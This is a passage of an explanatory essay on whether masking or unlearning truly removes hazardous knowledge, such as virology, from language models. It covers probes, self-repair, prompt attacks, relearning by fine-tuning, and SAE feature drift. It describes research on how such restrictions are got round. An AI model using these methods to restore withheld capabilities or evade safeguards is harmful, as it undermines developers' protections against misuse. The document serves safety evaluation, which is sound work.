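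An exam can also miss knowledge that the model still holds. A language model's last step converts the final activation into a score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the final activation is (a, b), and the logits for the answers "2004" and "2005" are b + a and b − a. Because b is added to both, the probabilities depend only on a. If b still encodes the right year, the model's answers don't reveal it, but anyone who reads b can find it.

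In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. Under their assumptions, the output can reveal none of the information while the final activation holds as much of it as before. They then looked for such information in unlearned models. For each layer, they trained a copy of the model's output step on part of the forget set to write answers directly from that layer's activations, then tested it on the rest.

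One test question asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish (2005). A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave a different wrong answer after each of three unlearning methods (2004, 2001 and 2000), but the probe three layers before the end produced 2005 each time. Across three benchmarks, including WMDP, the probe recovered much of the supposedly forgotten material. RMU had looked more thorough when tested with earlier linear probes, which only had to choose among a few options.

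### What to compare a probe with

A probe is trained on examples of the forgotten subject, so it can succeed by learning something new. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in image classifiers that had to forget one class of picture. The table gives percentage accuracy on the forgotten class for two standard image collections, one with 10 classes and one with 100.

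| Model | Output, 10 classes | Linear probe, 10 classes | Linear probe, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 0 | 77.4 | 85.2 |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0 | 92.5 | 79.0 |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ | 0 | 67.1 | 67.2 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that many unlearning methods mainly disconnect the model's output from features that are still there. The random-label result in the second column supports this, since the probe did almost as well as on the original model. But the probe also scored 77.4% on a model that had never seen the class, presumably because features learned from other pictures help to recognise new ones. Compared with that model, SCRUB and NegGrad+ left no extra information for this probe to find. With 100 classes, the same is true of all three methods.

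The right baseline also varies between experiments. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), which used the same 10-class collection, a linear probe on a retrained model scored only 45.1%. So a probe result for a masked language model means little without a result from the same probe on a model that never learned the subject.

The position of the probe matters too. A probe at layer 10 reads activations that a filter at layer 12 has not yet changed. Testing that filter requires probing the layers after it, where the remaining weights may have restored the knowledge. A single probe at the last layer, like the one Rauba and colleagues used, is not enough.

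### Information outside the SAE's dictionary

An SAE mask can act only on what the dictionary represents. Everything else ends up in the reconstruction error. A deny-list filter lets this error through, while an allow-list filter removes it but makes the model worse at the wanted task.

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) tested whether an SAE's reconstruction error holds traces of particular training documents. The researchers trained one detector on the reconstruction and another on the error to tell whether a document had been used to fine-tune the model. In Pythia models, detection was weaker from the reconstruction than from the full activation, but the error contained much of the missing signal. The error gave better detection than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six model families. Differences in document length and vocabulary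 did not explain the result.

This shows that the error can hold specific information about what a model has learned, but not that a masked model can still answer questions about virology. Detecting that a model has seen a document is much easier than getting the model to use the document's contents. In June 2026, Cui and colleagues reported that suppressed behaviour could return while the targeted features stayed blocked.

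A larger dictionary would probably represent some of the current error, but perhaps not all of it. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) isolated a part of the error that no linear function of the activation predicts. This part contained fewer features that a larger SAE might learn, but it caused a proportional share of the damage when an SAE's output replaced the model's activations.

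### Later layers can compensate

Even a well-aimed mask may do less than expected, because later layers can make up for part of what it removes, immediately and without further training. This is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer. Late feedforward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

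*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly between tokens. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, a step that divides the final activation by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the activation smaller, so what remains is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger than it would have been.

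They doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that no backup switches on. Some units always push against a signal, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. They describe a unit's contribution to the answer as

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal from an earlier component: 1 when the signal is normal and 0 when it is removed. γ is fixed, and is negative for a unit that opposes the signal. For example, if own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5, the unit contributes −0.3 normally and +0.2 after the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units in four models (7 to 9 billion parameters) that judged statements true or false. Of these units, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. The team had selected the units for their links to words about truth and falsity,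 so the proportions may differ for other units.

Layers also oppose one another when nobody has ablated anything. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, a layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has written. It reverses more when the previous layer writes more. A layer may therefore partly cancel a feature found at the layer before it, and they suggest this is one reason that steering a model through its features takes such extreme values.

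In scoping, self-repair mainly makes it harder to choose what to remove. A neuron can look unimportant when ablated because other parts of the model compensate for its loss. Self-repair is less of a problem in the final test, because the model is tested with its mask in place and the result already includes whatever compensation the remaining parts can provide.

The newest measurement suggests that larger models compensate less for ablation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested six Pythia models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They ablated the attention heads that retrieve the name and compared the models at the point where those heads' direct contribution had fallen by 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model made up for slightly more than the whole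 loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model was left with a loss of about 0.38 logits.

Much of the difference came from heads that normally lower the model's preference for the right name. They offset about 25% of the small model's final preference but only 5% of the large model's, so the large model had less to regain when their effect weakened. If the same holds for knowledge of a subject, masks would remove unwanted abilities more effectively in large models than small-model experiments suggest, but masking mistakes would also do more harm to wanted abilities. But retrieving a name from the same sentence is very different from recalling virology, so this result is only a reason to repeat the experiment.

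### Prompts that recover an ability

The third claim also needs a baseline, because a long enough prompt can make almost any model reproduce a text, if only by spelling it out. In their experiment with the Harry Potter books, Ghosal and colleagues used a model retrained without the books as the baseline. They searched automatically for prompts that would elicit passages from the books, and measured how much text each model produced relative to the length of the prompt. With the neurons assigned to the books switched off, the search did about as well as it did on the retrained model.

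That is good evidence for the third claim, at least for this kind of attack and for a mask built in during training. Post-hoc methods have done less well, and none of those that Yunis and colleagues attacked held up completely. Results can also depend on the attack. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. On average, these models resisted prompts found by automatic search better than an unfiltered model with circuit breakers did, but they did worse than that model when the prompt contained 16 example questions with answers.

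*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which no method should be able to recover what a model has truly unlearned. No useful model could meet this standard if it were taken literally. Some of the paper's tests put background text and example answers before the question, and such a prompt can teach a model something new as well as remind it of what it already learned.

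### Supplying the missing knowledge

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) raises a general objection to removing knowledge for safety. Suppose a model has perfectly forgotten what a tiger is. It still knows what a cat is, and it still has the concepts "big" and "striped", which it needs to recognise a zebra. A user can then define a new word for a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers under that name. Deleting "striped" would prevent this but would also damage what the model knows about zebras.

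The objection applies even to a model that never saw the forbidden material, which is the best result unlearning can achieve. In the shop's case, a visitor could paste a virology paper into the chat and ask about it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect such filters to be imperfect too.

*Digital Metabolism* (2026), an experiment in separating a model's reasoning from its stored facts, reports that training reduced the model's unaided recall of the chosen facts from 100% to 0%, and a linear probe's accuracy at one layer from 93.3% to chance. As intended, the model still used the facts correctly every time when the prompt contained them.

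O'Brien and colleagues tested the objection on their filtered models with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but models that combined filtering with circuit breakers did not. This supports treating removal as one layer of protection among several, since filtering limits the knowledge stored in a model while circuit breakers limit how it uses a text it is given. The combination still failed when an attacker both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model.

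They also reply that a person who can find the right paper for the model could simply read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing for their test, whose questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, but less so for a frontier model that can combine twenty papers and explain where an experiment went wrong. A company that keeps its weights private may even find the weakness useful, because it could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and give only trusted users access to a database that supplies it.

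Masks might work better than data filtering when a prompt contains restricted information. A mask that blocks the features for viruses also applies when a user pastes in a paper about viruses, whereas leaving such papers out of the training data does not affect the text in a prompt. But a user could still describe the subject in terms that the mask allows, such as calling a tiger a big striped cat.

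### A convincing test with fixed weights

No set of prompts can prove that every prompt will fail. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, an attack shows only that a model can behave at least that badly. A developer can still ask whether the masked model is any easier to exploit than one that never learned the subject. The test would run with the mask in place and include:

1. Questions that shortcuts cannot answer, with written replies as well as multiple choice, and a check that the replies are coherent. Questions on the wanted task and on harmless neighbouring subjects would show the cost.
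2. Linear and free-form probes at several layers after the mask, with the same probes trained on the model that never learned the subject.
3. Attacks designed against the masked model, including automatic search, rewording, other languages and example answers, with equal effort against the comparison model.
4. A separate test in which the prompt supplies the knowledge, to find out what the model adds for someone who already has the source.

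The comparison model takes the most compute because it has to be trained from scratch. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues have already released matching models trained with and without the text they filtered out. A researcher could mask the model trained on all the text and compare it with the one trained on the filtered data.

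## Does the restriction survive further training?

A mask that works while the model's weights stay fixed can fail when someone trains the model further. An attacker might do this on purpose, using downloaded weights or a company's fine-tuning service to train the removed ability back in. A shop might also weaken the restriction by accident when it trains its chatbot on something ordinary, such as a new returns policy.

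Anyone who holds the full weights can bypass some masks without any training, by leaving out an SAE filter, a clamp or an adjustable rank. This takes no data and almost no computing power. If the developer has deleted the neurons or modules, the model has to relearn the ability from text.

Setting a whole neuron to zero works as well as deleting it. The gradient for its outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, which is zero, and the gradient for its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, which are also zero. Ordinary training therefore cannot make the neuron active again, and any relearning must happen in the rest of the network. A mask over single weights is weaker because a zeroed weight usually still receives a gradient, so it becomes nonzero again unless the developer reapplies the mask during training.

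### How much text it takes to relearn biology

A relearning test can measure how much training it takes to restore an ability to a set level, or how much of the ability returns after a set amount of training. Shilov and colleagues used the first method. They took their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models, from which they had removed biology, and trained all the weights on an equal mix of biology and other text. They measured how much training each model needed to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. For comparison, they applied RMU to that ordinary model and retrained it in the same way.

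| Model | Fine-tuning steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model after RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter (no biology articles) | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter (no articles on neighbouring subjects either) | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking, reserved part deleted | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model recovered its biology knowledge seven times faster than the model trained with Selective Gradient Masking, presumably because most of that knowledge was still in the weights. Selective Gradient Masking resisted further training for as long as strict filtering did, although the masked model had originally trained on every biology article. For the first 150 steps, the masked model was also worse at biology than the strictly filtered model.

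The attack needed a lot of data but little computing power, so its difficulty depends on the attacker. The Wikipedia data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the attacker's 92 million tokens were two-thirds as much biology text as the original developer had. But the attack took only 350 steps, which is 3.6% of the 9,689 steps in the original training run, with batches of about the same size.

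Selective Gradient Masking had also left the model slightly worse at general knowledge, and that alone might make it learn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on earlier versions of the filtered models, saved after 8,500 steps for the weak filter and 8,000 for the strict one. At those points, the filtered models were about as good at general knowledge as the masked model, or slightly worse.

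The masked model now took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, and stayed ahead of the strictly filtered one for only about the first 100 steps. Shilov and colleagues conclude that general damage cannot fully explain the masked model's resistance. That seems right, but the check suggests that weak filtering is the fairer comparison, and that the masked model's small lead over the weakly filtered model in the main test may come from general damage. The check did not include RMU, but a general training penalty of about 5% is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

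At the start of the attack, the masked model's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, but the two curves later met. Shilov and colleagues take the faster initial fall as a sign that the deletion had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

These figures all measure how quickly a model relearns to predict encyclopaedia articles. The models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so the experiment couldn't measure how quickly a model would regain the ability to help someone work with a pathogen.

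### How much returns on a fixed budget

Roland and colleagues fixed the budget instead. In their experiment on children's stories, the attacker got 128 short passages on each removed topic, about 33,000 tokens, and 75 steps of fine-tuning. The table gives the compute ratio on the removed topics before and after the attack, where 1 means as good as an ordinary model. The last column is calculated from the other two, as

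share of the gap closed = (after − before) / (1 − before)

| Method | Before | After | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| LoRA adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |
| A fully fine-tuned copy for each topic | 0.72 | 0.81 | 30% |
| Post-hoc unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

The filtered models had never seen the removed topics, so the 41% they regained was new learning. GRAM regained about the same share, so this attack gave no evidence of leftover knowledge in its general weights. MaxEnt trains a finished model to give very uncertain predictions on the forget set, and the attack reversed nearly all of that effect. The adapters look best after the attack, but their general model was also worse at ordinary stories.

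GRAM's resistance depends on how often training freezes the general weights on restricted text. When Roland and colleagues always froze them, the attack raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.78. When they never froze them, the attack raised it from 0.89 to 0.97, which gave the attacker almost the full ability. The protection also tended to weaken as the number of removable topics grew. With between 4 and 20 removable topics, the ratios after the attack ranged from about 0.71 to 0.84, and the highest were close to those of the topics the model kept, which stayed near 0.9.

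In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the attacker had about half a million tokens on each removed subject, or 1.3% of what the ordinary model was trained on. The attacker could go through this sample up to 200 times, and Roland and colleagues recorded the best result during training. MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. GRAM, the adapters and the filtered models resisted about equally well.

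Roland and colleagues ran the same test on models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They report that larger models regained less of the removed subjects under attack, and that GRAM and the adapters again gave results close to those of data filtering.

Much of this trend may come from the design of the test. The attacker's sample stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew with the model, so the sample fell from about a fifth of everything an ordinary model had seen on a subject at 50 million parameters to about 0.2% at 5 billion. Roland and colleagues say that recovery should shrink for this reason, and that an attacker with much more data or computing power would partly recover the capability even from a filtered model. A test that gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the training data would show whether larger models resist better.

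### Filtering as the standard to match

Deleting a reserved part of a model is meant to imitate never having trained on the data, so it also matters how well data filtering survives further training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so the models could still learn from the rest of a document that mentioned medicine in passing. These models were ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than models treated with a leading unlearning method. They also cite O'Brien and colleagues, who found that filtering the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model made it about ten times more robust than adding safeguards after training.

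Three experiments on different subjects found that keeping knowledge out of the general weights had an advantage of roughly seven to ten times over post-hoc methods. A better post-hoc method would narrow the gap, but the agreement between the experiments makes it unlikely that the result is specific to one small Wikipedia model.

### Relearning after a post-hoc mask

An early test suggests that further training can undo the effects of pruning neurons from a finished model, even though pruning deletes parameters. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, pruned neurons tied to particular concepts, retrained the models and tracked where the concepts went. The models quickly regained their performance. Some concepts moved to earlier layers, and others moved into neurons that already represented similar concepts.

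This fits what Michaud and colleagues saw in their small networks, where a little training after pruning often restored part of an unwanted skill. The pruned neurons were gone in both cases, but the rest of the network had learned alongside them and still held much of what the skill needed. A model trained with a reserved part holds less of this in its general weights, because training on the unwanted text seldom or never updated them.

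Clamping features leaves all the weights in place, so it can resist relearning only if the clamp stays on. Muhamed and colleagues assumed it would when they tested Dynamic SAE Guardrails, their clamp that acts only on texts about the forbidden subject. Their attacker uses the model through a company's interface and cannot edit the weights directly. In the test, the attacker fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma-2-2B on the WMDP-Bio questions themselves for ten epochs (passes through the data).

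They tested the guardrails in two ways. In the simpler test, they fine-tuned the model without the guardrails and switched them on afterwards. In the other, they also kept the guardrails on during fine-tuning. Whenever a training text triggers the clamp, the listed features take a constant value, so no gradient passes back through them to the weights that would normally activate them. The SAE is frozen, so fine-tuning can't change it to help the attacker. The model can therefore learn the answers only through a route that avoids the clamped features.

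| Protection | Biology accuracy over ten epochs |
|---|---|
| RMU alone | Rose quickly, and ended above the ordinary model after the same fine-tuning |
| Guardrails switched on after fine-tuning | Rose gradually |
| Guardrails on during fine-tuning only | Near guessing for about six epochs, then recovered |
| Guardrails on during and after fine-tuning | Near guessing through the seventh epoch |
| RMU, with guardrails switched on after fine-tuning | Near 25% throughout |

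The best result, in the last row, comes from combining a change to the weights with a filter at run time. Running the guardrails during fine-tuning delayed relearning but did not prevent it, and also moderately lowered MMLU accuracy in the later epochs, which would matter to honest customers of a fine-tuning service.

This test was harsh in one respect, because the attacker trained on the exact questions in the exam. But a model can memorise that the answer to a question is C without relearning any biology, so the rise in accuracy may overstate how much dangerous knowledge came back. Fine-tuning on biology papers and then testing on the questions would have separated relearning from memorisation.

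The result also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With a rate ten times lower, accuracy hardly changed in any of the setups, including RMU alone. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that companies could cap the learning rate in their fine-tuning services. A cap would help against an attacker limited to ten epochs, but other attackers could train for longer. RMU would have seemed robust if tested only at the lower rate, so a relearning test needs to try several rates.

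### Training a new model to copy the masked one

A developer who has already trained a general model could try to make a mask's restriction permanent by distillation, training a new network from random weights to imitate the masked model's outputs. Knowledge that the mask keeps out of those outputs should not reach the new network. The new network also runs without a mask, so an attacker has no mask to remove.

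In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch by distilling an unlearned one. Rathi and Radford report that the new model could match one trained only on harmless data. This matters for post-hoc methods because it means unlearning can be useful even if it only hides an ability, as long as the ability stays hidden until the new model is trained.

The teacher in that work was an unlearned model. A teacher restricted by an SAE mask might work as well, but it would also pass on its faults. If the filter drops the reconstruction error, the student learns to imitate a slightly damaged model. If the mask misses some virology, the student can learn it. Training a new model from scratch also takes far more compute than applying a mask. That might be worthwhile for a small refund chatbot, since Michaud and colleagues found distillation a workable way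 to build narrow models, though it needs a lot of data. For a frontier model, it would mean repeating a large part of the original training.

### Ordinary updates and features that drift

Unlearning can also be reversed without an attacker. Shilov and colleagues cite 2024 research in which harmless fine-tuning on unrelated tasks brought back information that a model had supposedly unlearned. A shop that fine-tunes its chatbot on a new refund policy would have no reason to check whether the model had regained its knowledge of virology.

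Fine-tuning can also make an SAE mask out of date, because engineers choose its features by running texts through one version of the model. Fine-tuning changes the activations, so the same feature may then respond to different texts. The mask still blocks the features on its list, but those features may no longer match the subject it was meant to block.

A small invented example shows how this can happen even when the activations barely move. Suppose a virology question produces the activation (10, 1, 0.4) before an update and (10, 0.4, 1) after it. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same. Here it is

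(10 × 10 + 1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1) / (10² + 1² + 0.4²) = 100.8 / 101.16 ≈ 0.996

Now suppose the SAE subtracts the typical activation, (10, 0, 0), and has one feature for each of the last two positions. Like many recent SAEs, it sets a feature to zero unless its value is above a threshold, here 0.5. The feature values are (1, 0) before the update and (0, 1) after it, so their cosine similarity is 0. If the deny-list contains only the first feature, the question no longer triggers the clamp.

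In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) measured both kinds of similarity in Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 1 billion parameters. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the model, each on a different task. Three copies trained on 2,000 examples, and the fourth, which learned to call software tools, trained on only 50. The SAEs came from the model before fine-tuning and stayed fixed. The table compares each copy with the original at an early and a late layer, using SAEs with about 262,000 features.

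| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

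The activations hardly changed direction, but the features changed a great deal, especially in the late layer. The lowest figure is 0.557, though the paper's introduction gives it as 0.509. On the sentence task, the late layer's feature similarity had dropped to 0.740 after 400 examples and was still falling at the end of training. SAEs with fewer features showed the same pattern.

Muhamed and colleagues argue that their guardrails resist relearning because activations stay stable under fine-tuning, and they report similarities close to 1 between a model's activations before and after. But the guardrails rely on SAE features, and Chopra's results show that features can change even when the activations look stable. This may partly explain the gradual loss of protection in the relearning test. The guardrails have the advantage of acting at layer 3, because features in Chopra's model drifted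 much less in early layers than in late ones.

Chopra did not test a mask, and a similarity of 0.557 across all features does not mean that a particular list of 20 would stop working. There is also evidence that a dictionary can survive a large update. Muhamed and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B to restrict its chat version, and the guardrails worked despite the training that had turned the model into an assistant. However, they chose the features and set the threshold on the chat model, and nobody tested whether a list made for the base model would also have carried over.

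Chopra also examined which features fine-tuning disturbs, and found many with no obvious link to the task. In the late layer, for example, 4 of the 10 features examined for the sentence task concerned computer code. This would be worrying for a mask, since it suggests an update about refunds could disturb features for virology. But the sample is small, and a language model sorted the features into categories.

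The paper's claim that safety training mainly changes early layers is weaker still. It rests on counts of 30 features in the early layer and 10 in the late one. The method lists ten features for each direction of change it selects, so these counts reflect three directions in the early layer and one in the late layer. By the similarity measure, safety training changed the late layer more, as the other tasks did.

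The practical solution is to rebuild the mask after every model update. For the guardrails, this means running the forget and retain sets through the new model, choosing the features again and resetting the threshold, none of which requires training. If the old SAE no longer reconstructs the activations well, the developer also needs a new one, which takes much more compute. Skipping the rebuild is riskier with a deny-list than with an allow-list, because customers won't complain when a deny-list fails to block something it should.

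Masks are easier to update when the developer only wants to forbid something new. Muhamed and colleagues simulated four successive requests to make a model forget different sets of news articles. They either recalculated the feature scores over all the requests so far or added each request's features to the existing list. With both methods, the model continued to forget the articles and retain other knowledge, whereas methods that retrained the weights for each request did increasing damage.

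Removing knowledge during the original training avoids the problem of an outdated feature list, though later training might still erode the separation in GRAM. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models generalised better from refusal training on medical questions than an unfiltered model did, so removing knowledge of a subject doesn't necessarily make it harder to teach a model to refuse questions about it.

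### Models that keep learning

Some future models may keep learning while people use them, which would make ordinary updates harder to distinguish from attacks. If the refund chatbot updated its weights after every conversation, visitors who kept talking about virology would in effect be fine-tuning it on the subject. A more capable model might also infer the missing knowledge from what remains.

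A commenter on the LessWrong version of Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues' GRAM announcement asked whether the method would still be useful for models that can derive the removed knowledge from what they read. The reply was that the same question applies to data filtering, and that both would still be useful. In the reply's example, a user gives an advanced model a huge amount of virology to read, and the model derives instructions for a weapon from it. A company that hosts the model can monitor what it reads and step in before it answers. The user also has to pay for the model to process perhaps millions of tokens that a model with the knowledge would not need. Removing the knowledge therefore leaves the attacker no better off, and usually worse off.

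Monitoring is a good answer when a company runs the model and the virology appears in the prompt, but that is the easier case. Monitoring offers nothing once the weights are public. Even on a company's own servers, a monitor has much less to detect if the model works out the missing knowledge from ordinary chemistry and biology, at least until the model writes down the result. And if the model stores what it has learned in its weights, it needs to do the reading only for the first user. The developer would then need to repeat the relearning test throughout the model's life, or apply something like gradient routing to everything the model learns.

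### Why slower relearning is a cost and not a guarantee

Every model in Shilov and colleagues' test eventually relearned biology, including the filtered models, which had never trained on a biology article. This is expected, because a network that could learn the subject once can generally learn it again. At best, removal can make relearning take about as much training as teaching the subject to a model that never knew it. The filtered models needed 85 to 92 million tokens, so no removal method could have made those models need much more than that under the same attack.

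How much protection this gives depends on the attacker. Scientific papers are easy to collect, and fine-tuning is a common skill. The cost of retraining may well stop someone who would have asked a chatbot on impulse, but not an organised group with a budget. An attacker may also need the model to relearn only a small part of the subject, such as one laboratory method. That could take far fewer tokens than matching an ordinary model on all of biology, but none of these experiments measured how many.

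If the weights are public, only one person has to pay to retrain the model, because they can upload the result for everyone else to download for free. The cost is also likely to fall as computing gets cheaper, and Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to learn more from each document. A developer who has released the weights cannot strengthen the restriction later.

When a model stays on a company's servers, outsiders can retrain it only if the company offers fine-tuning or lets the model learn from its users. The shop's chatbot needs neither, so the developer should worry more that updates it makes itself will undo the restriction. Before each new version goes live, the developer can test whether the model has regained its knowledge of virology.
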